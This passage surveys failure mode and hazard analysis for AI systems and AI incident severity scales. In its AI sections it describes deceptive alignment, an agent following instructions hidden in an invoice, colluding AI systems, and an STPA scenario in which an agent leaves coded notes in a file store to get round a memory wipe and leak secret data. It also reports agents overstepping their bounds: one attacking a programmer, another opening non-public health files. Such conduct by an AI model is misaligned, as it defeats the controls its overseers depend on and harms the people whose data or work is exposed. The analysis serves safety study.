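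The case study by Sulaman and colleagues used one analyst for each method. The FMEA analyst found 21 hazards in the collision-avoidance system and the STPA analyst found 22, for a total of 30 different hazards. Eight came only from FMEA, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. Eleven came only from STPA according to the study's detailed list, or nine according to its summary. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience and the STPA analyst had five years in research, so the study partly compares the analysts as well as the methods.

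The overlap also gives a rough idea of what both analysts missed. FMEA accounted for 19 of the 30 hazards, and the STPA analyst found 11 of those 19, or 58%. If he found the same share of all the hazards that exist, there would be

$$\frac{22}{11/19} = 38$$

in total, and neither analyst found eight of them. The real number is probably higher, because some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are hard to see with any method.

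Practitioners of the older methods reply that their methods can include interactions. Sulaman and colleagues used a version of FMEA for software, which covers wrong outputs and faulty interfaces as well as broken parts, and found about as many software hazards with it as with STPA. Probabilistic assessments of nuclear plants have included common-cause failures and human error since 1975. This is a good answer to the claim that the older methods cannot represent such accidents, but a weaker one to Leveson's practical point, because an analyst still has to think of an interaction before adding it to a fault tree. The evidence seems to favour using both the older methods and STPA where the stakes justify the time.

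### Failures that no test would have revealed

The sociologist John Downer argues that some failures would escape any method, and in a 2011 article he called them epistemic accidents. They happen when engineers rely on a belief that is reasonable at the time and supported by their tests, but turns out to be false. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was not an epistemic accident, because a proper test of the legs and software together could have exposed the problem.

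Downer's main case is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the aircraft. Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a growing crack would turn when it met a reinforcing strap and open a small flap, which would let the air out safely. Tests had supported this. But on this old aircraft, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up and tore past the straps. The accident could have happened again to any 737 in the same condition, because it did not need several unrelated failures to coincide, as Perrow's accidents do.

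The case is open to dispute, because the NTSB blamed the airline's inspections and Boeing had already warned operators that the glue in these joints could fail. Downer's broader argument does not depend on this case. Every test leaves something out, such as age or salt air, and engineers have to judge which omissions matter. They cannot avoid this judgment by testing for longer. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, they would need about 3 billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to reach that total.

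In his later book *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that airliners have a good safety record because manufacturers change designs slowly and correct the problems that appear over millions of hours of flight. Reactors are too few and too varied for their makers to learn at the same rate. If he is right, a severity ranking deserves more trust for a familiar design than for a new one, even if the analysts were equally careful.

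The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries were new to large airliners. Leveson and Thomas report that the manufacturer expected a cell to vent gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. If the 787s in service, about 50 of them, each flew ten hours a day, the fleet flew 7,000 hours in those two weeks, and the estimate implied about a 1 in 1,400 chance that even one cell would vent gas. A ranking based on that estimate would have put the batteries far too low.

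An analyst cannot rank a failure mode that nobody has thought of, but can still rank possible losses and plan for them. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder does not have to predict every cause of sinking to provide lifeboats. The rule about holes in an airliner's fuselage likewise does not depend on predicting what causes the hole. Such measures protect only against losses that someone has imagined, and refrigerator designers in 1930 had not imagined damage to the ozone layer.

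## Failure mode and hazard analysis of AI systems

An engineer analysing an AI system first has to decide what to count as part of it. A language model by itself only produces text, but developers can connect it to tools, files and instructions to make an agent, which can carry out a task in several steps. Much of the harm an agent can do depends on those connections. Agents with narrow jobs are the easiest to analyse, because people can say what the agent should do and check whether it did.

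### A worksheet for an agent that checks documents

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to look for debts that a client has left out of its accounts. For each case, the agent reads ten documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. It extracts the amounts and dates, compares them, and lists anything that doesn't match. An auditor reads the list and signs off the accounts.

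Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested ways to monitor an agent like this one. They adapted four severity levels from the US military's MIL-STD-882E:

| Level | What the failure does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, Catastrophic | Compromises the integrity of the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
| L2, Critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings | A person reviews the results before anyone relies on them |
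| L3, Marginal | Produces degraded but usable results | Periodic sampling |
| L4, Negligible | Has minimal effect on operations | Handle automatically or defer |

The severity levels use the military's names but different thresholds. An L1 failure in an accounting agent can occur without hurting anyone, so it is not comparable with a Catastrophic failure in a missile.

An FMEA for the accounting firm's agent might include these rows:

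| Failure mode | Effect on the system | Level | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every document as if it were an invoice | Wrong or missing figures from other documents, so the agent misses errors in them | L2 | Check whether each extracted figure appears in the document | Pass the document's type on to every later step |
| Compares documents without having received them, and reports that they agree | The auditor relies on a check that never happened | L2 | Log how many documents each comparison received | Report "not checked" if the number is zero |
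| Makes up a figure or a reference | The auditor may sign off false accounts | L2 | Look up every reference | Reject any finding that has no source |
| Follows an instruction that a supplier hid in an invoice | An outsider can decide what the agent reports | L1 | Look for actions outside the task, such as opening unrelated files | Use a separate program to block actions the task doesn't need |
| Uses a client's old details from its stored memory | Some false mismatches, which the auditor can correct | L3 | Compare stored details with the new documents | Delete stored details when a case closes |
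| Keeps repeating a request to a slow tool | The case takes longer and costs more | L4 | Count the requests | Limit the number of retries |

The first two rows describe defects in the agent that Boston and colleagues tested. The other rows adapt entries from a list of 12 AI failure modes in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026). That list includes causes, warning signs and controls but no severity scores, so the severity levels here are illustrative judgements.

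The severity levels depend on what the auditor does. If the auditor rereads all ten documents, the first three failures waste time but do little other harm. An analyst who follows the military's rule of classifying by the worst potential consequence can't assume the auditor will do this, because the firm presumably bought the agent so that the auditor could read less. The analyst also has to apply the rule for safety devices to the second row. A comparison that always reports agreement is harmless when the documents agree, so the analyst has to assume they contain an error.

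### What the monitors found

Boston and colleagues gave their agent documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of them, they made one set without errors and one with a single known error, such as a wrong total or a date out of order. The other 20 had only a set without errors, which made 220 runs in all. Separate monitoring programs then analysed the agent's logs.

The agent missed all 100 errors. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but the pattern of findings was the same whether or not the documents contained an error. The researchers had hoped variation between runs would reveal the errors, but it did not. They concluded that two defects in how the agent's parts were connected had hidden everything else.

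| What the monitor checked | Findings | Level | Who dealt with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether extracted data came from the document | 10,057 | L3 | Automatic tracking |
| Two other checks within a run | 79 | L3 | Automatic tracking |
| Whether one stage took an unusual share of the time | 74 | L3 | Automatic tracking |
| Whether the agent extracted less than in other runs | 23 | L2 | A person |
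| Whether the agent processed every listed document | 220 | L2 | A person |

People therefore had to look at only 243 findings, or about 2% of the total. But 220 of those were false alarms. The simulator had counted hidden files that Apple computers create, so the monitor's expected count was 20 documents in each run when there were only 10.

A more serious problem was that Boston and colleagues had assigned a severity level to each monitor in advance, and they gave L3, "degraded but usable", to the one that caught the agent reading every document as an invoice. An agent that misses 100 errors out of 100 is not usable for finding errors, so by their own definitions this defect should be at least L2. Under the rules, all 10,057 findings of the defect went to automatic tracking. Boston and colleagues did diagnose it from those findings, but they relied on the fact that about 46 of them appeared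 in every run rather than on the severity level.

An FMEA analyst would have avoided this by tracing the defect to its end effect before choosing a level. The test is good evidence that simple monitors can expose a badly connected agent, but weak evidence that the levels direct people to the worst failures, especially as it covered one agent with two defects the researchers already knew about.

### Deceptive alignment as a row on a worksheet

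A deceptively aligned model behaves as if it shared its developers' aims while actually pursuing others. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use this as their example of an AI failure mode in an FMEA:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The model's alignment mechanism, such as training on human feedback |
| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment |
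| Cause | Training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers |
| Effect | Harmful actions that nobody asked for, with economic or physical damage |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Low but not zero |
| Detection | Extremely poor |

They conclude that the "resulting extreme criticality score" justifies significant investment in measuring and reducing the risk, but they do not calculate a score. Suppose an analyst calculates one using the car makers' risk priority number (RPN). Severity and difficulty of detection are both rated 10, and a "low but not zero" likelihood could reasonably be rated 1, 2 or 3. The other failure modes below and their scores are made up for comparison.

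| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment, if occurrence is 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 300 |
| An attacker extracts private data | 8 | 6 | 6 | 288 |
| The model gives dangerous medical advice | 7 | 6 | 5 | 210 |
| Deceptive alignment, if occurrence is 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| The model invents a legal citation | 5 | 8 | 4 | 160 |
| Deceptive alignment, if occurrence is 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

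Deceptive alignment ranks first, third or last of the four failure modes, depending on a guess at its occurrence score. If a score of 2 means one in a million and 5 means one in 2,000, as in the example of the brakes and the window motor, each step multiplies the probability by about eight. Scores of 1 and 3 then differ by a factor of about 60, and no failure data could settle a difference that small for deceptive alignment. The action priorities that replaced the RPN in the car industry change even more abruptly with the occurrence score. When the other two scores are 10, raising it from 1 to 2 changes the priority from Low to High.

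The occurrence score also means something different for deceptive alignment. For a window motor, it is the share of cars whose motor fails. But all copies of an AI model have the same internal parameters, so if one copy is deceptively aligned, the others presumably are too. A "low" score therefore describes how likely the analyst thinks it is that the model is deceptive.

Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for beliefs like this, in which the analyst starts with an expert's estimate and updates it after each test. Suppose that experts put the chance at 2%, and the model then passes a test that would catch half of all deceptive models and never accuses an honest one. The chance falls to

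$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98} \approx 0.010$$

or about 1%. If the test would catch only one deceptive model in ten, the chance falls only to about 1.8%. Poor detection thus keeps the occurrence score a guess, because tests that rarely catch the failure can hardly change the estimate.

This is a better argument for investment than the RPN. Improving detection would help developers catch a deceptive model and also find out how likely one is. The argument holds whether the occurrence score is 1 or 3, as long as the chance is high enough to be worth investigating.

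The worksheet's entry for the cause is also incomplete. Training that rewards tricking reviewers might produce a model that flatters people or hides its mistakes without any long-term aim. A model might instead pretend to be aligned so that training won't change it. Better reviewers might prevent the first problem but not the second, so an analyst should give each its own row.

### Reliability engineering with a count of use

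Reliability engineers estimate how often a system fails in a given amount of use. Pan and colleagues argue that this works for AI if analysts define in advance what counts as a failure and under what conditions the system will operate. Analysts also need a record of each failure and of how much the system was used, for instance in miles, hours of work or tool calls. They can then estimate a failure rate and make a written case for how far people can rely on the system.

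Analysts can look for failures at four levels: technical components, the agent's cycle of planning and acting, its conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. For example, an assistant for maintenance workers might retrieve an out-of-date procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician then follows. No part appears to have failed, so an analyst who checked only whether the model's answer matched the retrieved text would find nothing wrong.

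Pan and colleagues use records from self-driving cars tested on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019 to show why the amount of use matters. They counted disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2%, possibly chance |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
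| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1%, possibly chance |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, and Zoox's rate was about seven times higher. Collections of AI incidents usually lack rates, so Pan and colleagues use them only to classify causes. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger because they exclude cases where a car behaves dangerously and nobody takes over.

Pan and colleagues' other two cases are an image classifier under attack and a simulated driving system, and none of the three involves a language-model agent. They say that the statistical methods would transfer to agents once someone collects field records that include how much the agents were used, but that no such records exist yet. Until then, the results for cars show only that the method works on one kind of AI system.

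A low failure rate can be misleading if a few failures do most of the harm. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of agents are harmless while some are catastrophic. Suppose that 999 failures in 1,000 cost $100 each and one costs $10 million. The average cost is about $10,100. An engineer who studies 200 random failures has an 82% chance of seeing none of the $10 million ones, and would then estimate the average at $100.

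### Probabilistic risk assessment without failure rates

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adapts the nuclear industry's approach, which starts from a system's parts. Analysts instead list what the AI system can do, which dangerous subjects it has knowledge of, what tools and access it has, and which areas of life it could affect. They take each item in turn, suppose it is as strong as it could plausibly be while the rest stay the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then trace the steps from the system to the harm, and combine test results with expert judgement to estimate severity and likelihood.

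The output is a report card that lists a risk level for each scenario and the evidence and assumptions behind it. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands, each spanning a factor of ten, for example, because they consider precise probabilities unrealistic for events that have never happened.

They also separate harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by competence. The document-checking agent may miss a forged invoice because it reads documents poorly. It may also read them so well that a forger can use it to test fakes until one passes. An analyst who fills in a worksheet by asking how the agent could fail at its task would find the first problem but could easily overlook the second, because the agent does its task perfectly in that case.

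For a harm that involves misuse, Touzet and colleagues report the formula that Wisakanto's team suggests:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

If the three estimates are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 62. That range covers nearly a factor of a thousand, or about three of the bands. The errors may partly cancel out, but they probably won't if one overoptimistic expert supplied all three estimates.

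Wisakanto and colleagues have put the method into a workbook for developers and regulators. Researchers could test whether the method ranks risks reliably by having separate teams fill in the workbook for the same model and comparing their report cards. If the teams' answers differed by more than the width of a band, the bands would be too narrow.

### STPA on an AI company's own agent

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied Leveson's method to an AI company that lets an agent run experiments on its confidential code without being sure it can trust the agent. He started with six losses, a list of 18 hazards and a diagram of the people and programs that control the agent. For the demonstration, he followed one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending secret data outside.

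The output is a list of unsafe control actions, with scenarios that could cause them. In one scenario, a program wipes the agent's memory between tasks so that it can't carry information over. But the agent can also write to the company's file store, so it could leave coded notes there and read them after the wipe. Both the wiping program and the file store work as designed. An analyst using FMEA would have a row for "memory wipe does not work", but might not think of a wipe that works and still doesn't stop the agent from carrying information over.

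In another unsafe action, the team responsible for shutting down the agent acts too late. STPA covers this case, which a test of the model alone would miss, because its control diagram includes people. Mylius advocates the method and was demonstrating it, so his analysis is better evidence that the steps work for AI than that other methods would miss the same problems. He also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

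### Would the safeguards fail together?

Developers increasingly rely on several safeguards at once, hoping that one will work if another doesn't. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, first published as a preprint in October 2025, compare seven techniques for making a model safe:

- **Human feedback:** people rate the model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
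- **AI feedback:** another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers, then trains a new model on the combined result.
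- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai use "failure mode" for a condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. An engineer drawing a fault tree would call such a condition a common cause if it could defeat several techniques at once. Their table gives these results for seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
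|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Deceptive alignment appears early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
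| Narrow training on a bad task makes the model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing one | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three techniques that fit most easily into the way companies already build models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. A company that adds AI feedback and weak-to-strong training to human feedback may therefore get much less extra protection than it expects.

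Dung and Mai show how much correlated failure could matter with an example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently and 1 in 10 if they always fail together. Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten, and they are otherwise independent. The chance of total failure is then about 1%, or 100 million times the figure for fully independent safeguards, and an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely change it. The Shuttle's two O-rings shared a weakness in this way, as did the DC-10's three hydraulic systems.

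Debate and representation engineering, which share only the last condition, are the most promising pair in the table. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Each technique would need to be strong enough to keep the model safe if the other failed, and nobody had yet shown that debate works as part of training a leading model.

The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their table and text also disagree in places. Iterated amplification is listed in the table as not prone to deceptive alignment or collusion, but according to the text, it may be prone to both. Extreme capabilities are a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but the table marks this as unclear. Using the text's ratings would make these two techniques look less safe, but would not affect the finding about the three cheap ones.

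Simply counting weaknesses would also be misleading. Scientist AI has the fewest in the table, but one of them is that companies may not pay for it, and it can't protect anyone if it isn't used. Dung and Mai left out safeguards such as monitoring a model after release. These safeguards might fail for different reasons, so a company's full set of protections could be more independent of one another than the seven techniques are.

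### Why AI is hard to analyse this way

Four differences between AI and older machines come up repeatedly. AI systems have no stable failure rates, their behaviour changes with each new model, some of their users want them to fail, and a neural network has no separate parts like valves and pumps. People who apply failure mode and hazard analysis to AI accept all four points, and some of their answers are stronger than others.

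When failure rates are missing, Touzet and colleagues recommend asking experts for estimates in a structured way. In one study they describe, researchers showed cybersecurity specialists increasingly hard tasks that a model could do, then asked how likely attackers with that model would be to complete one step of an attack. Touzet and colleagues admit that such numbers are not necessarily more accurate than words, and warn that people trust precise figures too much. They still defend using numbers because each comes with a stated uncertainty and others can check and update it. This argument is persuasive for single steps that someone will later be able to observe, but much less so for deceptive alignment, where an expert might never find out that the estimate was wrong.

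Behaviour that changes over time is a harder problem. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modern AI to a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Pan and colleagues reply that engineers already retest machines after repairs. They would treat a new model, prompt or tool as a repair and no longer rely on the old evidence wherever the change could matter. This is sound advice, but it requires a lot of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. If the developer updates the model every month, keeping the evidence current takes about 100 test tasks a day.

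Adversaries make failure probabilities less reliable. Suppose a filter fails to block one in every 1,000 dangerous requests when people choose their wording at random. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it every time and share it with others, so the failure rate soon becomes a poor measure of the danger. Touzet and colleagues make a similar point about phishing, in which attackers learn from their first hundred failures. STPA avoids part of this problem because it doesn't use probabilities, but without them it can't rank attacks. Pan and colleagues put more trust in controls outside the model, such as a separate program that blocks any action the task doesn't need. An attacker who fools the model would still have to get past that program.

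An AI model's lack of distinct parts matters least for an agent with a narrow job, because many of the agent's worst failures occur in the interactions between the model and its surroundings. An analyst can list the agent's tools, files, permissions and human reviewers even if nobody understands the model inside. Mylius defends STPA on these grounds. But the approach treats the model as a single component that might do almost anything, so analysts can use it to limit what a deceptive model can do, but not to determine whether the model is deceptive.

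Several agents can also count as a single part. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same tasks. If two such agents each miss one error in ten, having the second check the first's work could still leave close to one error in ten undetected. The figure would be one in a hundred if their failures were independent.

The FAA regulates ordinary aircraft software by controlling how manufacturers write and test the code, an approach that works poorly for neural networks. A tester can satisfy much of the requirement to run every statement with a single input, because a typical network performs nearly the same calculations for any input. But the network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than by an engineer. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power,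 combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Because current AI models can't supply such guarantees, they want research on designs whose safety developers can prove.

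## Severity scales for AI incidents and AI risks

Nobody has reliable failure rates for most AI systems, but people report the harm these systems cause, and researchers can grade the reports by severity. Lawmakers and AI companies also set thresholds for harm that has not happened yet, to decide when a company has to file a report or add safeguards. The same event can get very different grades depending on whether the scale covers actual or possible harm.

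### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so is an AI hazard.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) adds two higher grades for actual harm. One death is enough for an event to count as a serious AI incident. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. Potential harm has only one higher grade, the serious AI hazard, which techUK, a British trade association, describes as an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. A near miss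 that might have killed one person therefore gets the same grade as one that might have overwhelmed a country.

Unlike the OECD, Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They use "hazard" for a flaw in the system, which is closer to how engineers use the word. If an agent almost deleted a hospital's records, that would be an incident under their definitions but a hazard under the OECD's.

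An older scale from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) does not separate actual harm from near misses. Its classes, which the AI Incident Database still displays, cover harm that occurred "or nearly occurred", so an event is "severe" whether it killed a small number of people or almost did.

### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades actual harm in 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). A language model rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The levels add measurable criteria to CSET's harm taxonomy (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker*).

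Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI company's agent, built the tool. He explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm, so the ratings can't show which category is worse.

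The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) later compared language models' ratings of incidents with people's. Two reviewers independently rated ten incidents and then agreed on a joint answer for each. Their initial severity ratings had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several models scored at least 0.31 when their severity ratings were compared with the joint answers.

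This is a low standard for the models. The reviewers wrote the joint answer themselves, so each would probably have scored higher against it than against the other reviewer. Comparing the models with that higher score would have been fairer. Ten incidents are also too few to show much about rare and severe events.

An incident that kills many people may still be rated below the top level. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) prints a few rows of the tracker's data. One row, dated 2018, lists an airliner's passengers and crew as the victims and is evidently the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. The model rated the crash's direct physical harm 4, whereas an aircraft engineer would put the crash in the worst class.

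### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a way to decide whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that define it), or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough to escalate, even without proof of harm.
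4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor grades them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached Level 4 or 5?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems?

The assessor then escalates the incident, sends an alert or discards it. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases:

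| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok make sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence spreads AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database exposed | Alert |
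| An agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
| An alleged plot to use ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly does not warn police about a user who later attacks a school | Discard |

The criteria worked best for a single severe event with a clear cause. They were harder to apply to the Grok images and the psychological harm, which both reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none. Gomez and colleagues escalated both after grouping the cases under the fourth criterion and judging the total to be worse. That seems sensible, but the assessors had to rely on their own judgement because the severity levels have no rule for adding up harm across categories.

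The test also can't measure how often the criteria would be wrong, because the people who designed the criteria also chose the cases and decided the answers. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently.

### Thresholds for possible harm

OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds for what a model could help someone do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. At both levels, "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the levels differ in how a model could contribute to harm rather than in the size of the harm. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical one during development as well.

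Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it could help expert teams create new kinds that might do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. COVID-19 had killed more than 7 million people by January 2025, according to figures in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025).

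Some AI laws define how severe an incident or risk must be for certain rules to apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Amendments in 2026 brought its text much closer to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027.

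| Scale | Deaths at which the top class begins | Money |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, for comparison | 1 | $10 million |
| EU serious incident | 1 | No figure |
| OECD disaster | No figure | No figure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100, counting serious injuries | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Thousands, counting grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
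| Anthropic's CB-2 | Far more than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | No figure |

The thresholds differ partly because they have different purposes. A regulator can read a report about one death, but AI companies could release almost no models if they had to stop work on any that might contribute to one.

California's threshold is based on risk, but companies mostly have to report only after someone has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues point out that stealing a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A company may know within hours that a thief has copied its model, but it cannot see what the thief does next. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which a company may have to report even if nobody was hurt.

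### One event on several scales

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The grades below are illustrative. They assume that nobody copied or misused the files and that no patient lost money or care.

| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident or hazard | An incident if opening the files breached someone's legal rights, otherwise a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm |
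| MIT tracker | 1 in most categories, perhaps 2 for privacy | Little actual harm |
| CSET's older classes | Minor or moderate | Harm that nearly occurred counts too |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Alert, or escalate if OpenAI had lost control of the agent | A near miss that crossed a border |
| EU serious incident | No | EU law does not protect an Australian portal, though a similar act in France might infringe privacy rights |
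| SB 53 | No, unless the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its controls | No deaths, injuries or large losses |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds | None | They apply to a model's abilities, not to events |

The "alert" is a judgement based on a similar case. Gomez and colleagues sent only an alert about the agent that attacked a programmer, so they apparently don't consider an agent to have escaped its developer's control just because it does something nobody asked for. A stricter assessor could disagree and escalate both cases, as well as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

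If the agent could have copied the medical records of a million patients, the actual harm would be the same, but an analyst following MIL-STD-1629A would have to grade the event by that worst possible outcome. In a real case, security researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database within three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm at Level 2 or 3 and the potential harm at Level 4 or 5.

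Grading an incident only by its actual harm rewards luck, since two companies with the same faulty safeguard can get different grades if a criminal exploits the fault at only one of them. Grading by potential harm requires someone to imagine what could have happened, and almost any security breach could lead to disaster if enough else went wrong. It would be better to record the two grades separately. INES, the nuclear event scale, compromises by counting a loss of safeguards but rating that alone no higher than Level 3.

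Ortega avoids the problem by defining incidents by a company's safety claims instead of by harm. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a serious threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would be an incident, which the company would have to report within 24 hours. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not enter government systems without permission, the Medicare event would count as an incident. A company could still reduce the number of incidents by making vaguer claims, so a regulator would have to check the argument first.

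### From one death to everyone

The top severity classes for AI, like the top class in the military standard MIL-STD-882E, have no upper limit. The MIL-STD-882E class starts at one death and, with about 8 billion people alive, covers a range of nearly ten factors of ten. OpenAI's "severe harm" category starts at thousands of people and still covers more than six. A scale for AI incidents with tenfold steps, like those of INES, would need ten levels to get from one death to human extinction.

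As with aircraft, this matters less where the class serves only as a threshold. Under SB 53, a company has to plan for a risk of 60 deaths and also for a risk of 60 million, and it can't avoid the duty by arguing about which one it faces. But a company or government that has to divide a budget needs to know more than the class. Suppose that one safeguard would prevent a 1 in 100 chance of 60 deaths and another would prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of 60 million. The expected deaths are

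$$0.01 \times 60 = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.0001 \times 60{,}000{,}000 = 6{,}000$$

Both risks are catastrophic under the law, and the first is a hundred times more likely, so an analyst who knew only each risk's class and likelihood would choose the wrong safeguard. Expected deaths would also understate the harm of extinction, because they exclude the later generations who would never be born.

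Even two or three extra levels would let a severity scale separate AI failures that could kill thousands of people from those that could kill billions. An analyst can often tell these apart without knowing how likely either is, so the extra levels would be useful even though nobody can estimate the chance of 60 million deaths from AI with any accuracy.

### Harms too diffuse to reach a threshold

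Some harms are large only in total. If thousands of unconnected criminals used AI voices to steal $200 from each of 10 million people, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold in SB 53, but no single incident would come close to that threshold.

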